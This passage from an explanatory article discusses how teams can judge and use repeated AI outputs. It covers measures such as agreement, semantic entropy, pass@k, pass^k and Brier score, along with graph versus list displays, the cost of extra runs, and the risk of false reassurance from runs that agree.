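High agreement among answers is useful when a team is looking up a fact, but it can be unhelpful when the team wants ideas. The pairings below are inferred from what each measure captures.

| Work | Useful measure | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | Agreement, and the claims that differ | Check the passages on which the runs disagree |
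| Generating ideas | Spread, such as semantic entropy or the number of distinct ideas | Ask differently if the ideas are too similar |
| Drafting work that somebody can check | pass@k | Produce several versions and choose one |
| Running a task unattended | pass^k | Set k to the number of times the task must succeed in a row |
| Forecasting | Brier score and calibration | Compare the AI, the members and the group |

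In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and they made a similar distinction between facts and creative writing. One of the paper's examples shows why the spread of answers matters. When asked many times to invent a historical figure, a model named most of them Elara. If four colleagues each asked privately for a name, several might bring "Elara" to the meeting and think it must be a good idea because they agreed.

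The best display may also depend on the work. Reif and colleagues built a graph that merges many replies. Each reply is a path that joins the others where the wording matches and splits from them where it differs. They compared the graph with a plain list in three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 people working alone. Participants were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of replies was more varied. The list was better for finding specific differences and for understanding a single set. A team looking for ideas might start with a graph, while the contract team should have the full replies at hand.

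For unattended work, k can be large. If an agent sends 20 notice letters unchecked, and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 82% of the time.

### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. At 20 cents a run, one shared set of ten costs $2, while four members each doing their own ten would cost $8. Agents can cost much more, so a spending limit is useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* lists a monthly limit for the organization as one of the set-up steps.

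People's time usually costs more than the runs. If four members each spend half an hour on the procedure, at $50 an hour, their time costs $100. If a wrong decision would lead to a $5,000 fee, the procedure would have to lower the chance of that decision by at least two percentage points to cover the $100. If the contract is short, somebody should read it first. Repeated runs make more sense when the source is long or the team doesn't know which passages matter.

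Extra structure can also make work worse. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer. As Sankaran and Banerjee summarize it, some pairs talked a task through, then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These pairs were less likely to produce a document at all, and the documents they did produce scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale. The cause is uncertain because of differences in timing, people dropping out and grading that favoured longer texts. Still, a team shouldn't assume that more steps will improve its work, especially close to a deadline. In the research sprint, two of the three teams admitted pushing ahead at the expense of quality.

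False reassurance seems to be the most serious risk. After a private vote, ten runs and a recorded decision, a wrong answer can look thoroughly checked even if all ten runs misread the same clause. A divided result can reassure people too, because with a split of seven, two and one, almost every member can find a run that agrees with them. The quiz teams kept most of their wrong answers when just one AI supported them. The contract team could guard against this by asking each member to defend an answer with a passage from the contract rather than the number of runs that gave it.
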